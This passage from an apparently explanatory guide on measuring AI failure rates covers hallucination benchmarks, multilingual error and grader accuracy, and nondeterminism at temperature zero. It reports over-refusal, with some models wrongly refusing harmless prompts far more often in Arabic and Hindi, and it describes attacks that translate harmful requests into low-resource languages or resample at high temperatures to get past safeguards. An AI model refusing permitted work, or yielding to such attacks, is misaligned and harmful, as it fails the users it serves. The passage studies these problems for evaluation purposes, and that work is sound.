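The software company Vectara runs the best-known leaderboard of this type. A small classifier compares each summary with its document, and the published rate is the share of summaries it labels inconsistent. More reasoning evidently did not make DeepSeek's summaries more faithful. In January 2025 Vectara reported rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1, which is based on V3 but reasons at length before it answers.

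Many leading models had hallucination rates of only a few per cent on Vectara's short documents by late 2025, when the company switched to about 7,700 longer articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Several strong models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had hallucination rates above 10% on the new articles. As with AA-Omniscience, the new documents changed the rates without any change in the models.

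In medicine, people have checked summaries by hand. Asgari and colleagues, whose study supplied the 1.47% quoted earlier, had a model write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of consultations between doctors and patients, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. Clinicians found that the transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes. They also found that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations and about 17% of the omissions significant for the patient's care.

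Omitted sentences aren't in the note, so Asgari and colleagues calculated the omission rate by dividing by the roughly 49,600 sentences in the transcripts. The clinicians found about 1,700 omissions and 191 hallucinations, or nearly nine omissions for every hallucination. The ratio of the two percentages, a little over two to one, understates the difference because their denominators differ. There were also more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations, and a team that looked only at hallucination benchmarks would miss the omissions.

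The 1.47% rate is per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the 191 hallucinations had fallen independently, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. Unless the errors clustered heavily, a hospital that reads 1.47% as the chance of a flawed note would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than twenty.

### Law and news

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools for their 2025 paper *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools search a legal database before they answer, which some vendors had advertised as a way to eliminate invented citations. The researchers wrote 202 questions, ran them through each tool and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research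 on 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%.

Lexis+ AI was more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI, although both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, or none, to more than 60% of the questions, so hallucinations made up over 40% of its complete answers. For Lexis+ AI, which answered about 65% of the questions accurately, the share was about 21%. Answering fewer questions lowered Ask Practical Law AI's rate per question, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon, but here the remaining answers were not very reliable.

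Some of the questions had a false premise, and the researchers chose others because they expected them to cause trouble. A law firm's ordinary work would probably include fewer such questions. The tools have also changed since. A newer test from the legal software company Harvey, which Artificial Analysis runs as Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, uses 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Graders check each finished document against the case files and give no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination. A supervising lawyer might judge the document in much the same way, but the score also reflects other faults, so a hallucination rate can't be calculated from it.

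The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current events. They assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%.

The 45% covers much more than false statements, though headlines often presented it as an error rate. Attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, some of which could still have been entirely true. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. That figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details, and the two need different remedies. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely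 because of poor sourcing. The audit covered 14 languages, but its pooled results are little help in judging whether an assistant is less reliable in one language than in another.

### Why some domains have higher rates

The results for biographies suggest that models make more mistakes about subjects that are rarely written about. Legal questions follow the same pattern. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked models without a search tool specific questions about randomly chosen American federal court cases, and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on district court cases, which are far more numerous but receive much less commentary per decision. Current models know much more, but recall is still a weakness. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78%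 of the reasoning questions correctly but 58% of the knowledge questions. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 78% and 50%.

A paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, on which OpenAI's article about hallucinations is based, describes the effect of rare facts mathematically. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a stranger's. If the training data contain N examples of such facts, the singleton rate, s, is the share of those examples whose fact appears exactly once.

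The singleton rate can be used to estimate how often new text will contain facts missing from the training data, an idea that comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If 20% of the animals that a naturalist has recorded belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unrecorded species is also about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would belong to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for these people about as often as the text does, but it can only guess the dates.

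The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays, ignoring leap years. The N term allows for chance in the training sample. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the probability the model gives to its more confident answers with how often those answers occur in its training text. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the N term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem sets no useful limit.

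The theorem rests on several conditions that a deployed product may not meet. It applies to a model that relies only on its training data, while many products can look facts up. It assumes that facts follow no pattern, but a name often hints at a person's nationality, and a case number at its year. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in the training text, and customers may ask about other things. Finally, the theorem gives only a weak bound if δ is large. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but it would be so badly calibrated that δ would be close to 1.

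For this reason OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable. In its account, they originate when a model learns to predict text, and survive later training because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn nothing, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

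p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, which is how AA-Omniscience computes its net score. At 90% it is nine points. A medical product might want the harsher penalty, while a quiz app could do without one.

The SimpleQA results for the two models fit this explanation but do not prove it, since gpt-5-thinking-mini differs from o4-mini in much besides its willingness to guess. OpenAI wanted the main leaderboards to reward expressions of uncertainty, and Artificial Analysis has since given the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its general index of model capability, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same questions. A strong model can have a very low hallucination rate on this test, as Gemini 4 Argon does, but the rate for OpenAI's own models rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2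 Astra. Either the incentives have not changed enough or some other part of training outweighs them.

Critics have questioned whether abstention is practical. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer a large share of their questions. This objection is weaker for a hospital or a law firm than for a consumer app. It also applies less to products with a search tool, which can often answer correctly where they would otherwise decline.

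Xu and colleagues used computability theory to prove in 2024 that any language model must give wrong answers to some questions. The proof sets no minimum for how often this happens, so it matters less for an occurrence rating than the reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who argued that enough good training data can make the probability of such errors negligible.

A missing source can raise the error rate even when the facts are common. In the billing assistant's FMEA, the model invents a refund deadline based on what shops usually offer after a search returns nothing. This problem is inherent to news, because the events took place after the model's training ended. Adding a search tool also introduces new failures, such as citing a page that doesn't support the answer. These citations made up part of the count for the legal tools.

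### How often users ask such questions

Benchmark designers tend to discard questions that every model gets right, because those questions cannot separate models. That makes the benchmark better for ranking models but worse for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use. On the revised AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 17% of the questions wrong, an error rate that would be too high for most products in everyday use.

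The rate isn't zero on easy questions either. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how consistently models answer easy questions. The best model scored 92.4%. A model loses credit for a question if it makes even one mistake in many attempts, so this score does not imply an error rate of 7.6% per response.

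Suppose 1% of the online shop assistant's conversations include the kind of obscure factual question found in AA-Omniscience, and the model answers 12% of those questions wrongly, as Claude Fable 5.2 does. These errors add 0.12 percentage points to the failure rate. If the shop sells antiques and a fifth of its customers ask such questions about makers and dates, the errors add 2.4 points. The shop can't learn from the benchmark score how often its customers ask such questions. Counts of factual errors in real ChatGPT traffic already reflect what ChatGPT's users ask, but a shop would still have to examine its own conversations.

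The choice of model depends on the same information. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gives about a sixth as many wrong answers as Fable but leaves more than five times as many questions without a full answer. The antiques dealer might well accept that tradeoff. The billing assistant should find nearly all its answers in the shop's own documents, so a test of how faithfully each model follows those documents would be more relevant than either figure.

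## Comparisons across languages

Most of the benchmark figures so far come from prompts in English. A shop that also serves customers in Turkish or Icelandic needs to know whether its assistant makes more mistakes in those languages. It probably does, especially in lower-resource languages, which have little online text for a model to learn from. But the two main comparisons of hallucination rates have conflicting results, partly because the tools that count errors also work better in some languages than in others.

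### An estimate for 30 languages

The widest comparison is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* by ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025). They tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models. For each language, they chose articles from its Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write two questions about each, for 51,133 questions in total. The models wrote long answers from memory.

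That is too much text to check by hand, so the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as a detector. It takes a Wikipedia article and an answer, and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or sound. They trained it on about 30,000 English passages with deliberately inserted errors, machine-translated into the 30 languages.

The researchers then corrected the detector's count using its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags.

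hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds the hallucinations it missed. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of Turkish and the detector flags 900. Its measured precision for Turkish is about 90%, so about 810 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Its recall is about 84%, so the true total is about 810 / 0.84 = 964 tokens, and the estimated hallucination rate is 9.6%.

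The average rate across languages ranged from 7% for the best model to 12% for the worst, and smaller models generally had higher rates than larger ones. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83% of tokens), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.81%). Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

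The models wrote longer answers in languages with more text online, so the share of answers with at least one mistake could be higher in German than in Sindhi even if the number of mistakes per token were the same.

### Why planted errors can distort the estimate

To measure precision and recall, ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers and then insert errors into them. But precision falls as errors become rarer, as the billing example showed. Take an imaginary detector that flags 80% of wrong tokens and 2% of sound ones:

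| In 10,000 tokens | Text with planted errors | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens | 3,000 | 200 |
| Wrong tokens flagged | 2,400 | 160 |
| Sound tokens flagged | 140 | 196 |
| Precision | 94% | 45% |

Applying the 94% precision to the 356 flags in the ordinary text gives an estimated hallucination rate of 4.2%, about twice the true rate of 2%. At a true rate of 10%, the same formula would give 11.6%. A fivefold difference between two languages would look less than threefold, so this bias could hide a real link between hallucination and the amount of text online. The correction for sensitivity and specificity described earlier avoids this problem, because neither figure changes just because errors are rarer.

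Ul Islam and colleagues checked their method in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They paid people to label GPT-4's altered passages, recalculated precision and recall from the human labels, and re-estimated the rates for three models. The new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.83, which the researchers consider high enough to justify using GPT-4's labels for the other 25 languages.

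The check is weaker than it looks because both sets of estimates use the same counts of flagged tokens, so they would correlate even if the new precision and recall figures were poor. The human annotators also labelled text with planted errors, so their labels can't show how precise the detector is on ordinary answers. Their labels weren't fully independent of GPT-4's either. The researchers admitted only annotators who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4 in a trial, and when five annotators labelled the same passages, the researchers kept the labels of the one who agreed with GPT-4 most.

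Using human labels instead of GPT-4's changed the comparison between languages. It lowered the estimated rates by about 25% for German and 15% for Russian, and raised them by 8% for Chinese and 11% for both Arabic and Turkish. If the detector flagged 10% of tokens in both German and Turkish, the estimated rates would be 10.4% for German and 10.7% for Turkish with GPT-4's labels, and 7.9% and 11.9% with the human labels.

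The correction may also account for much of Hebrew's high rate. The detector found only 33% of the planted errors in Hebrew, so the formula multiplies the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Dividing the corrected rates by these multipliers shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. If the detector is better at finding natural errors in Hebrew than planted ones, the 16.81% estimate is too high.

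The study also leaves out the languages where one would expect the most trouble. The researchers had hoped to include more language families, but GPT-4 wrote too poorly in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil to produce the test passages. The lack of a correlation therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well.

### Higher rates in Danish and Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the pattern that ul Islam and colleagues had expected but not seen. In their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, a model receives a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. A classifier then flags any tokens in the answer that the passage does not support. They tested five models in four languages. The table shows the smallest and the largest model:

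| Language | Qwen3-0.6B: tokens flagged | Qwen3-0.6B: answers with a flag | Cogito 70B: tokens flagged | Cogito 70B: answers with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15% | 19% |

Icelandic had the highest rate for all five models, whether Thoresen and Smart counted tokens or answers. The choice of unit therefore can't explain the disagreement by itself, though it changes the size of the gap between languages. For the smallest model, the Danish rate is about twice the German rate when measured per token, but three times the German rate when measured per answer.

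Differences in how software splits words into tokens add to the uncertainty. An Icelandic word usually breaks into more tokens than an English one, so the classifier has more chances to produce a false positive in each answer. Thoresen and Smart warn that this may inflate their rates for lower-resource languages.

Model size explains little of the disagreement, since Icelandic remains the worst language even for the model with 70 billion parameters. The studies differ more in their tasks. One tested recall, while the other tested whether a model stuck to a passage it was given, as a billing assistant should. The 30-language study also drew its questions from different articles for each language, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones.

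Detector errors are another likely cause. Thoresen and Smart published their classifiers' flags without correcting for mistakes. In tests on planted errors, the Danish and German classifiers mislabelled about 10% of tokens. In the answers of the four larger models, the classifiers flagged only 7% to 8% of Danish tokens and 3% to 5% of German tokens, so false alarms could account for much of those rates. Thoresen and Smart expect the problem to be worse in lower-resource languages, where the training data are noisier.

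German is the only language in both studies, so they don't contradict each other about any particular language. Asking the same questions in every language gives a cleaner comparison. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, translating several thousand simple factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but gave wrong answers in the other three languages.

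Accuracy fell sharply in the lower-resource languages across the tests. Some of the drop may come from the measurement, since about a tenth of the translations checked had faults. Automatic marking also agreed with human judgment in over 95% of cases in English, but in the other languages the figure was just over 88%. Still, the questions were the same in each language, so a real gap is more likely than not for open-weight models. The results don't establish how large the gap is for the leading commercial models.

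### Harmful output and refusals

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages made them far more likely to get past a leading model's safeguards, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Developers have since added more languages to their safety training and tests.

Among widely spoken languages, English is no longer always the safest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results in seven languages for prompts that clearly broke its rules and for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The first two columns below show how often a model gave a harmful response to the first kind, and the last two how often it wrongly refused the second:

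| Language | Harmful: Opus 4.6 | Harmful: Sonnet 4.5 | Refused: Opus 4.6 | Refused: Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 1.40% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.81% | 1.09% | 0.07% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 2.66% | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 1.54% | 0.54% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 2.08% | 1.06% | 0.13% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 2.91% | 0.82% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 1.96% | 0.35% | 0.06% |

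Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses about seven times as often in English as in Arabic. For Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, English had the lowest rate of the seven languages. An analyst therefore can't assume that one model's ranking of languages holds for another. Anthropic gives no margins of error by language, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Opus 4.6 also refused harmless prompts about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. A team that looked only at harmful responses would conclude that the model served Arabic speakers better than English speakers. Wrongful refusals, like unanswered questions, belong in an FMEA as a separate failure mode.

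Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages but reports only one combined rate. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmful responses to 5.3% of the harmful requests, under deliberately strict grading. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, the rate was 0.5%. The system prompt made a larger difference than language had made for Opus 4.6. A team that writes its own system prompt would need to test it in each language it supports.

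Smaller models still show the older pattern of more unsafe responses outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English, but five to eight in each of five other languages, from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. With only 75 prompts per language, the differences among the five could be due to chance, and the true English rate could be as high as 4%. The gap between English and the other languages is too large to be explained by sampling error, but nobody checked whether the automatic grader made more mistakes outside English.

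Safety training also seems to carry over poorly to languages with very little text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of activity inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, this signal was usually less than 10% as strong as in English. A model with a weak signal might still refuse, or might produce text too garbled to be useful, so the result is not a failure rate, but it is a reason not to apply the system-card figures for French or Korean to Hausa.

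### Graders outside English

An automatic grader that is less accurate in one language can create a false gap in failure rates between languages or hide a real one. Suppose the billing assistant gives wrong answers 1% of the time in both English and Icelandic. In English, the grader catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 0.3% of correct ones, so it reports a failure rate of 1.1%. In Icelandic, it catches 60% and mistakenly flags 2%, so it reports 2.6%. The assistant would appear to fail more than twice as often in Icelandic, although its true failure rate is the same in both languages.

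The evidence suggests that graders are less accurate in many other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as graders. In one, Fu and Liu measured how consistent such graders were across 25 languages. The average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was only about 0.3. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and larger models did not reliably do better.

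Language-model graders can err in either direction. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A grader with this bias would miss failures and make the product look safer than it is. Thoresen and Smart worry about the opposite error, too many false alarms. Harmful output is also difficult to grade because the harm may depend on local context. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a test in 28 languages in which language-model graders had trouble recognising subtle cases such as microaggressions.

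Eight of the 33 papers did not compare their grader with human or reference labels in any language, so the researchers could not tell how accurate it was. One team built a grader for five languages but checked it against human labels only in English. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may grade better, but a team can't assume that a grader with high accuracy in English is as accurate in other languages.

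A modest amount of training data in the target language can help error detectors a great deal. Datta and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. Detectors trained on examples in the target language lost much less accuracy between English and Bengali than the model itself did. Detectors trained only on English examples did poorly in other languages.

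### A language with no measurements

For a language that nobody has tested, an analyst should assume that hallucinations are at least as common as in English, and probably more common if the language has little text online. The size of the increase is much harder to guess. In Thoresen and Smart's results, the share of answers flagged in Icelandic was 6 to 18 times the English share, depending on the model, and the share in Danish was about 3 to 9 times. The 30-language study found only a threefold difference between the languages with the highest and lowest rates, and no link between the rate and a language's resources.

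No single multiplier fits these results. If the billing assistant's failure rate is 0.25% in English, multiplying by 1 to 18 gives a range of 0.25% to 4.5% in Icelandic. These multipliers come from small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose errors in Icelandic may not predict those of a leading commercial model well. A cautious team would use the upper end of the range until it had its own measurements. For harmful output in a low-resource language, there is too little evidence for even a rough range, and good results in widely spoken languages should not be used as a substitute.

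The team would learn more from a small test than from any extrapolation. A fluent speaker could check the assistant's answers to 300 customer questions in Icelandic. If none were wrong, the failure rate would probably be below 1%. If six were wrong, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. The questions should come from Icelandic customers where possible. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites work in which safety filters built mainly for English became much less accurate when researchers fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

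The team should also report the Icelandic failure rate separately from the overall rate. If 2% of conversations are in Icelandic and 4% of those fail, they add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. But a customer writing in Icelandic still has a one-in-25 chance of a wrong answer, so the failure needs its own line in the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

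## Experiments on temperature and repeated runs

On most services, the same question can get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software is supposed to always pick the most likely token. A team testing the billing assistant therefore can't rely on that setting to avoid repeated runs. Even an answer that never changes can be wrong. In the experiments so far, raising the temperature has usually changed how failures are distributed across prompts much more than it has changed the average failure rate.

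### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates the score of the token "14" by adding 10.0 and four terms of 0.04. If it starts with 10.0, the first addition gives 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The same happens with the other three terms, so the final score is 10.0. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. Suppose the token "30" has a score of 10.1. The model will output "30" if the computer adds the large number first and "14" if it adds the large number last.

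The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server groups requests from different customers into a batch. The software then divides the additions among the processor's cores in the way that is fastest for that batch size. The same question can therefore get different scores at busy and quiet times.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that batch size was the main cause of differences between repeated runs of a language model. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work. But when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. When they multiplied a single row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for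 that row differed.

They also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not have changed a failure count. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

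Making a model's output repeatable slows generation. On the much smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* later reported an average slowdown of 34% for the same model on the serving software SGLang. It used longer responses, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while its deterministic mode produced only one.

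A shared server can slow down more. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of a server handling 11 requests by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Newer methods such as *CoRun* (2026) reduce this loss. *CoRun* controls the size of the batches instead of replacing the kernels, and generates 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant software. But SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, still lists the deterministic mode as off by default, and vLLM's equivalent, described in *Batch Invariance*, is also optional. A team that rents a model from a provider should assume that identical requests can get different answers unless the provider states otherwise.

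Both programs can also repeat a response at temperatures above zero if the request includes a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed fixes the random draws, but rounding errors in the probabilities can still differ between runs, so a seed alone does not guarantee the same response.

### How often the answer changes

Rounding can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. It never changed when they repeated the test with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit numbers most services use.

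Even rare changes add up over a long answer. When a fine-tuned version of the model solved maths word problems, the top token changed at about 0.65% of steps, and the average answer was 119 tokens long. If the changes are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹, or about 54%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the 256 answers differed between the two batch sizes.

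Most of these differences do not affect whether an answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. When one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered the MATH500 set of maths problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was only about 1 percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was 0.1 points.

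On AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points. Each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. A team that compares two models on a few dozen questions at temperature zero could easily mistake rounding errors for an improvement. Using 32-bit numbers throughout would prevent most of this variation, but it doubles the memory and time needed.

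Hardware seems to matter less when the number of questions is large. Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* and concluded that "decisions need not be hardware-dependent".

For harmful requests, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, compared changes in wording with changes in the grader's verdict. Each of 876 requests went to the model five times at temperature zero, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance:

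| Model | Requests with five identical responses | Requests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 9% |

Qwen's wording changed on most requests, but the verdict changed on fewer than one in ten. The grader gave different labels to identical Qwen responses on 9 requests, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 changes in verdict came from the grader.

Rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their scores shifts by a small amount Δ, a probability p changes by approximately

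p(1 − p) · Δ

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small model, a typical shift was 0.08 in BF16, the 16-bit format that most services use. That shift moves a probability of 0.5 by 2 percentage points, but a probability of 0.03 by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the billing assistant has a 3% chance of giving the wrong refund deadline, rounding would typically move it to between 2.8% and 3.2%, a change too small to affect an occurrence rating.

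Researchers have not found a batch size that avoids this variation. Fu and colleagues measured more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues measured more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. Input length can matter more. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, 512-token inputs produced no rounding differences at any of three batch sizes, but 384-token inputs produced them at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who used only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that the service was repeatable.

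### Temperature and hallucination

Raising the temperature can have almost no effect on factual errors when the answer is in a document the model has been given, even though it makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o's accuracy was between 98% and 99% at every temperature from 0 to 2. But this excludes outputs that did not have the required format, which made up about 7% of the total at temperature 2. These would also be failures in a product that passes the output to other software. *MedVH*, a test of hallucination about medical images, also found little change with temperature in a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

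The effect on questions answered from memory depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each question from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge to a range of open-weight models ten times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models:

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
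|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 41.0% | 48.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 35.5% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 17.4% | 17.5% | 17.7% |

The base version was trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant. Its error rate rose by 16 percentage points, while the error rates of the two large models hardly changed. Commercial assistants are usually large and instruction-tuned, so the last two rows are a better guide to their behavior.

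A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so these results may not hold for longer text. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write descriptions of molecules and found that they became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents, had less clear results. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the average number of detected errors per document fell from 2.48 to 1.80 without safeguards and rose from 0.12 to 0.24 with them. These averages imply only 25 documents in each condition, so the increase with safeguards was from three errors to six. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

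### Temperature and harmful output

Studies appear to disagree about how much temperature affects harmful output. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to keep refusals stable at high temperatures, cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that changing the sampling settings alone can substantially increase harmful responses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues repeated that work on two Llama 2 models and traced much of the increase to how Huang and colleagues had counted failures.

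Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 combinations of settings. They used a scoring model to pick the response most likely to be harmful and judged the prompt by that response alone. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at every combination of settings. About 20% of responses were harmful at nearly every combination, and this rate changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response, but others that had almost never produced one began to do so occasionally. Users usually see one response per request, so the rate of about 20% is the relevant one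 for an occurrence rating. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

Larsen found a similar pattern in four newer models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, the verdict changed between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, but Larsen suggests that this may be because the models wrote less coherent text, not because they were safer. Verdicts changed mostly on requests where the rules are unclear. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related requests had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

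These experiments used small or old models, and several of the newest commercial models no longer let customers set a temperature. The results are therefore weak evidence about how large the effect is in current products.

### An example with ten prompts

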